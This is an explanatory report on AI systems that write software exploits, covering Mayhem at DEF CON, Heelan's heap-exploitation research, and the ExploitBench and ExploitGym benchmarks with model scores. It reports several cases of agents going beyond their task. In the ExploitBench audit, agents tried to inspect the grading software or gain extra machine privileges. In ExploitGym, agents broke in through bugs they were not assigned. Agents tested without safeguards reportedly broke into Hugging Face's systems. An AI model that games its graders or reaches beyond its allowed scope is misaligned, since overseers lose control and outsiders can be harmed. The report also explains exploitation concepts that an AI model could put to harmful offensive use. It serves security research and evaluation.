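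The finalists applied preset policies, according to Computerworld, so their skill came from the people who wrote those policies. They didn't learn to hack by playing the contest, even though it had much of what made Go suitable for self-play, including clear rules, an automatic score and evenly matched opponents.

### Last place against human teams

The prize included a place in that week's main hacking competition at the DEF CON conference, against 14 human teams. Mayhem came last, with 72,047 points. The winning team, from Carnegie Mellon, had 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem had 73,368.

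Brumley considers Mayhem's result competitive, and Mayhem was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. But the organisers had adapted the competition to the format of the machine contest, in which a team could earn points just by keeping its programs running. If the scoring was similar, the gap was larger than Mayhem's 63% of the winning score suggests.

Some of the people involved explain the result in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast from Mayhem's makers. The machine contest had used roughly a hundred programs, many of them easy, while the human one had about a dozen, all very hard. There was also a technical problem. Both contests gave each team a record of its network traffic, which is valuable because it contains the other teams' attacks, but the DEF CON record had the sender and receiver swapped. The human players noticed and swapped them back. Mayhem couldn't make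 sense of the data until Alex Rebert, its team captain, spent much of a night fixing it. The rules allowed this, so Mayhem finished last even with some human help.

Mayhem surprised the winners once by exploiting a flaw they had found but thought too annoying to pursue. The flaw let them write a single zero just outside the permitted memory. That zero made the program restore the wrong values from the stack, which opened up a second way to attack it. A solver can easily keep track of such details, which people find hard.

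Mayhem had no comparable advantage in deciding what to look for, since it recognised only the kinds of flaw its makers had specified. One of them, Ned, says on the podcast that a crash is not enough, because someone still has to combine it with existing techniques, which change every year.

### Five kinds of unsolved problem

Three years before the contest, the security researcher Julien Vanegue objected in *The Automated Exploitation Grand Challenge* (2013) that most research switched the defences off or allowed only very limited ones. He listed eleven central problems in generating exploits against modern systems. The problems fall into five classes, and AEG did not fully solve any of them.

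| Class | The difficulty | What AEG did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the exploit | Say what counts as success, precisely enough for a machine to check | Used one fixed goal, opening a command shell |
| Generating inputs | Build inputs that pass every check on the way to the flaw | Solved the conditions for one path at a time |
| Managing the state space | Decide which of the countless paths and memory states to examine | Used length limits, hints from people and a ranking |
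| Composing primitives | Combine several limited abilities into the desired effect | Went from overflow to control in one step |
| Learning the environment | Find out addresses and other details that the target hides | Measured them on its own copy, without full randomisation |

Modern defences make the last two classes unavoidable. If the hotel's server randomises its addresses, the attacker has to read one of them and use it in the next request. A fixed input can't do this, because the second request depends on the server's reply to the first. The exploit has to be a program that reads each reply and calculates what to send next.

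The classes also affect each other. A longer exploit passes through more states of the target, which makes the path explosion worse. And if the goal is all-or-nothing, such as opening a shell, leaking an address doesn't count as progress because it doesn't open a shell by itself.

### Heelan's separate stages

Avgerinos and colleagues expected in 2011 that adding heap overflows to AEG would be "a straight-forward extension". The heap is the memory a program reserves and releases as it runs. A few years later, members of the same team listed heap overflows in modern systems among the difficult problems. Sean Heelan later did his doctorate on heap overflows.

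An overflow on the stack reliably has a return address ahead of it, but an overflow on the heap damages whatever happens to be stored next, which may be of no use to an attacker. The attacker therefore has to get something valuable, such as a stored address, placed right beside the overflowing buffer. They can only do this indirectly, by making the program allocate and free other blocks of memory.

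Heelan's *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* covers PHP and Python. An interpreter is a program that runs scripts, and the attacker can supply a script but wants to escape the limits the interpreter puts on it. The script gives the attacker a convenient way to reserve and release memory.

In 2009, Heelan built a system similar to AEG. He came to believe that all such systems, including every entrant in the Cyber Grand Challenge, shared a conceptual flaw. They tried to convert an input that crashed a program into an exploit in a single step. When people write exploits, a crash is usually just the start, and they discard most of the input that caused it once they understand the bug. The multi-stage stray-zero exploit at DEF CON suggests that the old approach could sometimes do better, but Heelan found no earlier research that used the idea of a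 primitive.

Heelan's thesis split exploit generation into stages and gave each its own solver. It mostly replaced symbolic execution with methods like fuzzing, which are much faster on large programs but need some measure of progress. Heelan argued that nobody had used fuzzing to generate whole exploits because the search was too large and had no reasonable feedback. Each stage is a smaller search, and a suitable measure of progress is easier to find.

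Heelan's system first had to discover the weird machine's instructions. It split the interpreter's own tests into fragments of script and ran variations of them to see which ones allocated or freed memory and which created objects worth corrupting. A similar search looked for primitives by observing what happened when an overflow hit those objects.

Arranging the heap required a separate search. An early version tried random sequences of fragments. A later version used a genetic algorithm that selected for sequences that brought the two chosen pieces of memory closer together, and it solved far more of the test problems. The distance between the two pieces works as a graded reward and, unlike the score for reversing CAT, can be measured without knowing the correct answer.

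Heelan also changed the order of the work, because finding a heap arrangement could take much longer than building the rest of the exploit, and many arrangements would turn out to be useless. The system first tried to build an exploit using a special version of the memory manager that provided the needed arrangement on request. It looked for a real way to produce the arrangement only if this attempt succeeded.

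Suppose, for illustration, that producing an arrangement takes ten hours, checking whether it leads to an exploit takes ten minutes, and one arrangement in twenty does. Producing each of twenty arrangements before checking it takes about 203 hours in total. Checking all twenty first and then producing only the useful one takes a little over 13 hours.

The stages communicated through templates, which are unfinished exploits with marked gaps. A person could write most of an exploit and leave the heap arrangement to the system, or arrange the heap by hand and leave the rest to the system. Like the outline for reversing a list, a template replaces much of the search with a person's knowledge. Templates also kept the system useful when one stage was unsolved, whereas earlier research had aimed almost entirely at full automation.

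Heelan tested the complete system on ten vulnerabilities in PHP and Python, which it was given and didn't have to find. The thesis also left out address randomisation and operating system kernels, so it covered combining primitives much better than learning the environment.

Even this limited version took years of work, and Heelan thought a proper solver for just one of the stages might need its own PhD. In 2019 Heelan expected future systems to rely on templates rather than automate the whole process. By 2026 Heelan was testing language models on exploit writing, using one general model in place of the separate solvers.

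## Can partial progress on an exploit be measured and used?

Heelan's system needed a separate measure of progress for each stage of an exploit. *ExploitBench* applies the same idea to a much harder target, Chrome's V8 engine. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who exploits a given bug in the version of V8 it currently runs, even if the bug is already public. For the benchmark, Lee and Brumley split the work, from reaching a flaw to running the attacker's own instructions, into 16 abilities. They wrote software that checks each one, so a run that falls short of full control still gets a score.

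### What an agent has to demonstrate

Each ability has a flag, a yes-or-no record that the agent has demonstrated it. The 16 flags fall into five tiers.

| Tier | What the agent has to do | Flags | How the software checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | Run the function and the lines that the patch changed | 2 | A special build of V8 records which lines ran |
| Triggering it | Make the flawed version misbehave | 3 | It compares crashes in the flawed and patched versions, and looks for memory errors |
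| Control inside the sandbox | Locate and forge objects, and read and write memory there | 4 | It sets tasks with fresh random values |
| Control outside the sandbox | Find addresses hidden by randomisation, and read and write any of the program's memory | 5 | It sets similar tasks outside the sandbox |
| Taking over | Redirect the processor, then run the attacker's own instructions | 2 | It picks a random destination and a random text |

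The grading software tests the exploit itself instead of relying on the agent's claim of success. To check whether an exploit can read memory inside the sandbox, the software puts a random 32-bit number there and has the exploit fetch it. It runs this test three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the exploit is right every time. Guessing would work about once in 8 × 10²⁸ attempts. For the final flag, the exploit has to pass a random text to the operating system through a request that JavaScript cannot make.

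The changing layouts were necessary. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which is useless once the layout changes. None earned credit. The audit also recorded 19 failed attempts by agents to inspect the grading software or gain extra privileges on the machine.

The scoring is strict about reliability, and an exploit that works two times out of three gets no credit. But agents keep every flag they earn, even if a later submission wouldn't earn it, so a mid-range score can come from several programs that nobody has combined into one exploit.

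### How far the models got

The benchmark consists of 41 known V8 bugs, with the normal defences switched on. For each bug, an agent gets V8's source code, debugging tools, a short description and the patch. Lee and Brumley gave each of nine models three runs per bug and 300 turns per run, and the agents could ask for a grade as often as they liked. The table shows the number of bugs on which at least one of the three runs reached each stage.

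| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the processor | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per run | $204 | $51 | $30 |

The first row is not very informative, because the patch shows which lines were wrong and often includes a test that runs them. The rows below it are more informative. A pass-or-fail test would have given Opus 4.7 the same score as MiniMax M2.7, which triggered only six of the bugs and never gained control. A test that measured nothing beyond crashes would have hidden most of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Epoch AI describes a similar problem with older security tests, on which both models scored so close to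 the maximum that the gap between them was hard to see.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the sandbox stops the publicly available models but is no barrier to Mythos Preview. However, they base the claim about Mythos Preview on only the 21 bugs where it escaped the sandbox, so their sample excludes every case where the sandbox stopped it. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and escaped on 60% of them. Once out, it ran its own code on 86%. The sandbox was therefore the biggest obstacle for Mythos Preview too, though a much smaller one than for the public models.

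Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each bug it fully exploited.

Accounts differ on who ran the trials. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran the trials of its own models and Lee and Brumley verified the results, but Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. This is less worrying because the same software, rather than people, checked every submission.

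The models' training data may also include descriptions of these bugs, since all of them are public. Changing the memory layout prevents a model from reusing a published address, but not from reusing a published technique. Copying is unlikely in at least one case, though. Lee had once discussed a way of exploiting one of the bugs with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for it, and they had dismissed the idea as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made it work without any public description of the technique. The published exploits for that bug depended on luck, while Mythos Preview's worked nearly every time.

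### Does each step take ten times as long?

In Lee and Brumley's measurements, Mythos Preview reached the flawed code after 63 turns on average, first gained control inside the sandbox after 139, and first gained control outside it after 206. These figures don't support their claim that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last. Tenfold growth from 63 turns would put the next stage at turn 630, but every run ended by turn 300.

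These averages make the later stages look quicker than they are, because they leave out the runs that never reached those stages. All 123 runs reached the flawed code, but only 99 gained control inside the sandbox and 41 outside it. Some of the others might have succeeded with a few hundred more turns.

Lee and Brumley use the tenfold figure to argue that more turns would not have let the weaker models succeed. Their better argument for this is that runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, rather than mostly at the turn limit.

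### Bugs that don't crash

To run JavaScript quickly, V8 uses a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates frequently used code into processor instructions while the program is running. A bug in the compiler often makes the translation wrong. Suppose the compiler wrongly treats a number as never more than 10 and leaves out a step for larger numbers. If the number is 11, the program carries on with a wrong answer. It doesn't crash, and the tool that watches for memory errors reports nothing, so an agent that triggers the bug sees the same result as one that misses it.

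None of the publicly available models gained any control from a JIT bug. They did best on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled programs in a browser. In many of these bugs, V8 treats one type of data as another, which often causes a crash.

The missing crash is probably only part of the explanation. To exploit a JIT bug, an agent has to work out how several rounds of optimisation affect each other and when V8 will compile a function. The relevant WebAssembly code is smaller and easier to follow. Lee and Brumley put more weight on this difference in difficulty than on the missing crash, but the benchmark can't separate the two causes, because the bugs that are harder to reason about are also the ones that rarely cause a crash.

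An agent can still succeed without a signal. Mythos Preview got no more feedback than the other models, yet it fully exploited three bugs that Lee and Brumley place in the JIT family, along with six in WebAssembly. The other nine came from an older group that they don't sort by type, so it's hard to say how much the type of bug mattered. An agent can also produce its own signal. For example, it can run the same code with and without the compiler and compare the answers. In the example above, only one of the two runs would handle 11 correctly.

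### Coaching

In a second set of runs, the software reminded the agents to submit something if they had gone 50 turns without asking for a grade, to wrap up when they had used three quarters of their turns, and to continue if they stopped early. These reminders were automatic and contained nothing about the bug, although The Decoder calls them "human hints".

The reminders helped GPT-5.5, which gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, but it also had about three times as many service failures that cut a run short, so the reminders may not have caused the drop.

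Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 bugs without reminders and 16 with them. Cheng and colleagues count 21 bugs exploited in at least one of the two settings. If all three numbers describe the same runs, the model exploited 13 bugs in both settings, five only without reminders and three only with them. These differences look more like luck than an effect of the reminders, which suggests that three runs per bug are too few to show everything a model can do.

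With Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.5 exploited one bug to run its own code, which it hadn't managed in the standard set-up. Its average cost per run also fell from $51 to $10.

### Could a model learn from the flags?

The Opus 4.7 runs show what the flags could add to training. None of them succeeded in running the model's own code, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given every run zero. But 64 runs triggered the flaw, and 24 gained some control inside the sandbox. About half the runs triggered the flaw, so learning whether a run had done so would have provided about as much information as the result of a Go game between evenly matched players.

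The flags would have stopped helping once a run had to escape the sandbox, because none of these runs got any control outside it and no flag marks partial progress toward an escape. To train a model like this one, somebody would have to add smaller steps or start with an easier sandbox.

Lee and Brumley argue that their checks are suitable for training because the same submission always gets the same score under the same random settings, whereas a language model's grades can vary. They advise against using the reminders because a model might learn to depend on them. They did not train a model on the flags.

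Published training experiments have mostly used other security tasks. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) is about code-breaking puzzles, and *Pentest-R1* (2025) is about penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. *Minerva* (2026) gives partial credit, but for labelling threats correctly.

### Training on crashes

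*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its language models, gives the clearest account of training on real software flaws. In about 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks, the model received a program and a description of a known bug, and had to build an input that triggered the bug. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continuously tests open-source software, supplied tens of thousands of suitable bugs.

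The main difficulty was deciding what to reward. A large program may crash in dozens of ways, so a reward for any crash would teach the model to find the easiest one. Xiaomi gave credit only if the input caused the right type of error in the right function. It considered checking that the patched version no longer crashed, which is close to what ExploitBench does, but found this unreliable because if a patch is incomplete, the patched version still crashes on a correct input and the model would get no credit.

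For each task, the model makes 16 attempts. In simplified form, training then compares each attempt's reward R with the average for the group:

A = R − average R

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success gets an A of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failure gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all 16 fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing, so Xiaomi discards the group. This happens 19% of the time for a task the model solves once in ten attempts, and 98% of the time for a task it solves once in a thousand. Triggering a known bug is therefore a much better starting point for training than writing a complete exploit.

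The new models did far better than the previous version on security tests, but they also improved at ordinary programming.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known bugs) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| DeepSWE (ordinary programming) | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

Xiaomi changed much more than the security tasks between versions, so we can't tell from these scores how much the crash training contributed. The two new models make a better comparison. Flash, the smaller model, triggers bugs as well as Pro does, but Pro scores nearly twice as high on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. Learning to trigger bugs evidently isn't enough to make a model good at exploiting them.

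One comparison tests the same base model with and without extra security training. MopMonk AI, a Chinese team, trained DeepSeek V4.1 Flash further for security work, and the resulting model solved 211 ExploitGym tasks, nearly 60% more than the original, according to 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026). This is good evidence that specialised training helps, but not that rewards for partial progress caused the improvement.

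### Progress without special training

Models can also become good at writing exploits without training aimed at security. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its skill to general improvement. In Xiaomi's comparison, it scored 70.0 on ExploitBench, well above MiMo-V2.6-Pro, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0. Some of Opus 5's general programming tasks may have involved memory errors or debugging, which would be useful practice. But given Anthropic's description, a model probably doesn't need a reward for each step of an exploit to get this far.

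Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 flags without reminders, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Mythos 5.1, gives an average of 11.80, or 12.61 with reminders. Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 runs (54%). Its average without reminders is 74% of the flags, less than the 78.0 that Xiaomi reports for the older Fable 5, so the two companies probably average scores differently. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists the newest model's results on other security tests but not on ExploitBench.

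Anthropic's own graded tests show the same gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. In one test, a model has to find a flaw in fully patched open-source software, with no hint about where to look, and take it as far as possible. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each caused at least a crash in about 79% of trials. They reached the top level, redirecting the program's execution, only 4, 13 and 17 times respectively, and 17 is about 2% of the roughly 830 starting points.

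### Attacking software that reports no flags

V8 is open source, so an attacker can add checks to a private copy to see which of 16 steps is complete, which a real target doesn't show. Lee and Brumley's extension for this took about 1,000 lines of C++, a small job for an experienced engineer or a current AI agent. The attacker would then try the finished exploit on a copy without the checks.

An agent may not need checks that report partial progress. ExploitGym has none, and Mythos Preview still wrote working exploits there. Agents in ExploitGym can use a debugger to see whether a value in memory has changed as they intended. This gives them much the same information as a flag, but they have to know what to look for.

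Researchers already knew which intermediate abilities were useful for exploiting V8 because people had been writing exploits for it for years. A different browser engine would need some new checks, and an unfamiliar kind of software might need a new list of steps.

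## Which bugs and defences still stop AI systems?

ExploitBench covers 41 bugs in a single JavaScript engine. ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues also released in May 2026, covers 898 bugs in much more varied software. Researchers can switch the targets' defences on or off, and comparing the results gives some idea of how much those defences hinder an AI attacker.

Of the 898 bugs, 520 are in ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 are in V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and what every other program may do. For each bug, an agent is given an input that triggers it and has two hours to use the bug to take control of the software.

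### Breaking in through the wrong bug

An attempt counts as a success only if the agent captures the secret and a second agent, the judge, confirms that it used the assigned bug. These are the results with the defences off:

| Model | Secrets captured | Successes | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
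| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two leading models captured nearly the same number of secrets, but GPT-5.5 got 90 of its 210 through some other bug. The count without those 90 is more useful to a company deciding how urgently to patch a particular bug, because the company needs to know whether that bug is exploitable. The total matters more for an intruder, who can use any bug that works.

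Usually, the agent had come across a more powerful flaw close to the assigned one. Occasionally it decided the assigned bug was useless and searched the rest of the program by reading the code or fuzzing. Nobody had asked the agents to look for other flaws, though they may have remembered some instead of discovering them, since the targets are old versions of public software. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym without the usual safeguards went much further and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts.

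The success counts depend on the judge's accuracy. Wang and colleagues checked two AI judges against human experts on 58 attempts. The one based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated bug, an error rate of about 7%, and was right about the rest. The Opus-based judge was the only one used for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, whose trials Anthropic ran. If it accepted exploits of unrelated bugs at the same rate in those trials, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count, which is too few to change the ranking.

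Mythos Preview may also have had a small advantage. Wang and colleagues mention that it received an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues write that all the models had identical prompts.

### Why the kernel is harder

With its sandbox off, V8 was no harder to exploit than ordinary programs for the three models that had enough successes for a useful comparison. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the available bugs in both groups, GPT-5.5 exploited 14% of the ordinary bugs and 15% of those in V8, and GPT-5.4 exploited 7% and 8%. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, and the raw counts give that impression because the benchmark has far fewer V8 bugs.

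Within V8, the agents did better on bugs that people had reported than on bugs that Google's automatic fuzzing had found. This is probably because people are more likely to report a bug that looks dangerous, whereas a fuzzer reports any crash.

The kernel is harder to exploit. GPT-5.5 exploited 11% of the kernel bugs, Mythos Preview exploited 6%, and no other model exploited more than one bug. Wang and colleagues give four reasons why the kernel is harder.

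Arranging the heap of a single program is difficult, as Heelan's doctoral work showed. Arranging the kernel's heap is harder because all the programs on a machine share it, so other programs keep changing its layout while the attacker is arranging it.

Many kernel bugs are also races, which are triggered only if two operations happen in a particular order within a tiny window of time. Suppose one try in 10,000 hits the window. If misses are harmless and the agent can try ten times a second, it will succeed after about 17 minutes on average. If every miss crashes the machine and a restart takes a minute, the agent gets only 120 tries in two hours and has about a 1% chance of success.

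Changing a kernel's version or a few build options can alter its behaviour so much that an exploit for one build needs a new strategy to work on another. A technique the model learned from a published exploit may therefore be of little use.

Finally, an agent learns very little from a kernel crash. When an ordinary program crashes, the debugger and the rest of the machine keep running, so the agent can see what went wrong. A kernel crash can take down the whole machine, and watching a kernel from outside requires a special set-up.

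None of this explains why GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many kernel bugs as Mythos Preview but trailed it everywhere else. The two models evidently have different strengths. Of the bugs that any model exploited within two hours, Mythos Preview alone exploited 56 and GPT-5.5 alone exploited 26.

### Turning the defences back on

Wang and colleagues then turned on standard defences and reran the tasks that each model had solved. All three kinds of target had randomised addresses. Ordinary programs also had stack canaries, V8 had its sandbox, and the kernel had a rule that stops unprivileged programs from reaching some of its features.

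| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| The other four models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%, while the weaker models kept none. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differed most in V8, where they kept 45% and 11% respectively. This fits the results from ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview often escaped the V8 sandbox and GPT-5.5 rarely did.

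One of GPT-5.4's exploits, for a bug in V8, shows what the defences can block. Google's fuzzing had reported the bug in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The five-line input that triggered it crashed only a special build for developers, while the normal build reported a harmless error. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying cause and changed the input until the normal build read memory that it shouldn't. It extended this to reading any of the program's memory, and then to running its own code. With the defences on, GPT-5.4 failed because randomisation hid the addresses it needed and the sandboxes blocked the later steps.

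The agents that got past the defences mostly seem to have used known weaknesses. Some overwrote only the part of an address that randomisation doesn't change and guessed a few of the remaining bits. If four bits are unknown, for example, one guess in 16 is right, so an agent that can reset its target can easily retry until it succeeds. In V8, agents escaped the sandbox using methods that people had already published.

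### What the second run leaves out

Mythos Preview's 45 successes with the defences on are 5% of the 898 tasks, but it might be able to exploit more than that. The second run left out the 741 tasks it had failed in the first. It would presumably fail most of them again, since defences don't make a bug easier to exploit. But each task got only one attempt, and an agent that fails once may succeed on the next try.

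Luck also makes the defences look stronger than they are. If an agent can exploit each of 100 bugs half the time, it will exploit about 50 on the first run and about 25 of those 50 on a second run, even if nothing changes. A useless defence switched on between the two runs would therefore appear to block half of the attacks. To measure the real effect, Wang and colleagues would have needed to repeat the solved tasks with the defences off as well.

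Chance therefore probably explains some of the drop from 157 to 45, but it can't explain all of it, at least for the other models. Four of them went from 38 successes to none, which would be very unlikely by chance unless their first successes had been flukes.

The results also don't separate the effects of the different defences. Randomised addresses force an attacker to find out where things are in memory, whereas the rule about kernel features can stop even a skilled attacker from reaching the flawed code at all. It would be useful to know how many of the nine kernel exploits that Mythos Preview lost were blocked in this second way.

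### One bug and six sets of obstacles

ExploitGym has many bugs but only two settings for the defences, whereas Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, used a single bug and varied the obstacles around it. The bug was a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, so the models could not have learned from a published exploit. Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and tested them in six scenarios.

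The scenarios had different modern defences, restrictions and goals. In some, the agent couldn't assume anything about how memory was arranged at the start, or couldn't write fixed memory offsets into the exploit. The goal was to open a command shell, write a file or connect back to the attacker's server, depending on the scenario. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

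In one of the toughest tests, Heelan removed QuickJS's own functions for using files and the operating system. The processor kept a protected copy of every return address, so overwriting the original did not help. Other checks restricted where the program could jump, and a sandbox prevented it from starting a shell. The agent had to write a file, which takes several steps in the right order. GPT-5.2 did this by chaining seven calls to existing functions.

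ChatBotKit's *When Exploit Generation Becomes a Commodity* puts the cost of an exploit at roughly $50 of computing. GPT-5.5's successful runs in ExploitGym cost an average of $23 each, or about $260 per working exploit once failed runs are included. The $50 is more comparable to the $23, because Heelan's bug was one the agents could exploit. Somebody who has many bugs and doesn't know which are exploitable will pay more.

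Opus 4.5 did surprisingly well here, given that the newer Opus 4.6 kept none of its 15 successes when Wang and colleagues switched on the defences. The main reason is probably the bug, since some bugs give an attacker much more control than others and Heelan's evidently gave a lot. QuickJS also runs scripts, so an exploit can read an address and then use it, which it can't do in a program that only reads an image file.

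heise online's *AI and Security* contrasts the study favourably with vague reports of AI attacks, because Heelan published the prompts and tools and discussed the limits of the results. The most obvious limit is that this was one bug in one program. QuickJS is tiny compared with V8 and has nothing like V8's internal sandbox. The experiment shows that a long list of defences doesn't necessarily protect a small program with a bad enough bug, but it can't tell us how often agents would succeed against a browser.

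### More time, and bugs that may be impossible

With a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of its ExploitGym tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. Wang and colleagues therefore gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task, with the defences off.

Opus 4.6 exploited about 15 bugs in the first half hour and almost no more in the remaining five and a half hours, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting new ones at the end. Extra time evidently helps a stronger model much more, so a test with a short time limit understates its advantage.

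Together, the models exploited 239 of the 898 bugs across all the runs. We can work out from the overlaps between models that the two-hour runs exploited 190 of these, so the six-hour runs added 49. Most of the 49 presumably came from Mythos Preview. But the six-hour runs were also a second attempt at every task, so we can't attribute all 49 to the extra time.

No model exploited the other 659 bugs, and some of them may be impossible to exploit. For example, a bug might only let a program read one byte too far. The tasks drawn from kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for kernel exploits, can be exploited because each came with a working exploit, but for many of the others nobody has ever written one. This makes the scores hard to interpret. If a third of the 898 bugs were unexploitable, Mythos Preview's score of 17% would mean it had exploited 26% of the rest.

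Some failures also had little to do with the bug. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had concluded that the bug wasn't exploitable. They may sometimes have been right, but Opus 4.7 spent only 14 minutes per task on average and succeeded less than half as often as its predecessor. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

The results also come from models running without the safety filters that normally apply to public users. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools.

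### Scores since May 2026

Newer models have far better scores, though the numbers come from different set-ups.

| Date | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
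| | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |

The May scores come from Wang and colleagues. The June scores are OpenAI's, as reported in Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. The September scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

GPT-5.5's score almost doubled between May and June. A longer time limit would explain some of this, as would counting every captured secret, since GPT-5.5 had captured secrets on 23% of the tasks in May. The increase is bigger than the gap between most of the rival models in September, so small leads in this table mean very little.

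The September comparison has its own problems. OpenAI ran its models without the six-hour limit, although it says they work fast enough that this matters little. Anthropic uses a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks and has each model judge its own exploits, so a model that judges too leniently would get a higher score.

Even so, 42.4% is about 370 tasks, well above the 239 that all the models together had solved in May. If OpenAI counted only exploits of the assigned bug, then at least about 130 of the bugs that no model exploited in May are exploitable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra legitimately solved some tasks from a set that OpenAI had chosen for being extremely hard or impossible.

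These scores probably describe targets with their defences off, the benchmark's usual setting. For targets with defences on, the best recent evidence is from V8. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which keeps the sandbox on. Mythos Preview had fully exploited fewer than half of the benchmark's bugs in its standard runs. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra might have seen these old bugs in training, so it also tested the model on 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the newer bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limit on turns.

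The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old exploits. The new test also used official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 bugs may not be exploitable under its conditions. But the new bugs are a better guide to how well the model would exploit a newly reported flaw in V8, and it failed on most attempts.

The best models usually succeed when a browser's outer defences are missing. In a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, a model gets 50 groups of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs without its usual sandbox. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, Mythos 5 did so in 221, and Opus 5 in 131. This test is easier than ExploitGym in one important way, because the model can choose a promising crash from the set.

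### Tedious defences and solid ones

People who work with these systems disagree about how much defences still help. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, agents make "tedious mitigations useless" because they can keep improving an exploit by themselves. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an AI-assisted attack that went from a bug to running code in a few hours. The target was Ladybird, a new browser that doesn't yet have the defences of its older rivals. Calif estimates that a specialist team would need months to get that far in Chrome, and their code would still be inside a sandbox. Calif attributes the difference to 18 years of security engineering.

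Some defences only make an attack more laborious. A person might give up on an exploit that needs hundreds of small adjustments, but an AI agent doesn't get bored and can make a few hundred more attempts with little effort. Other defences take away what the attacker needs, so more attempts don't help unless the attacker can find another way round or a flaw in the defence itself.

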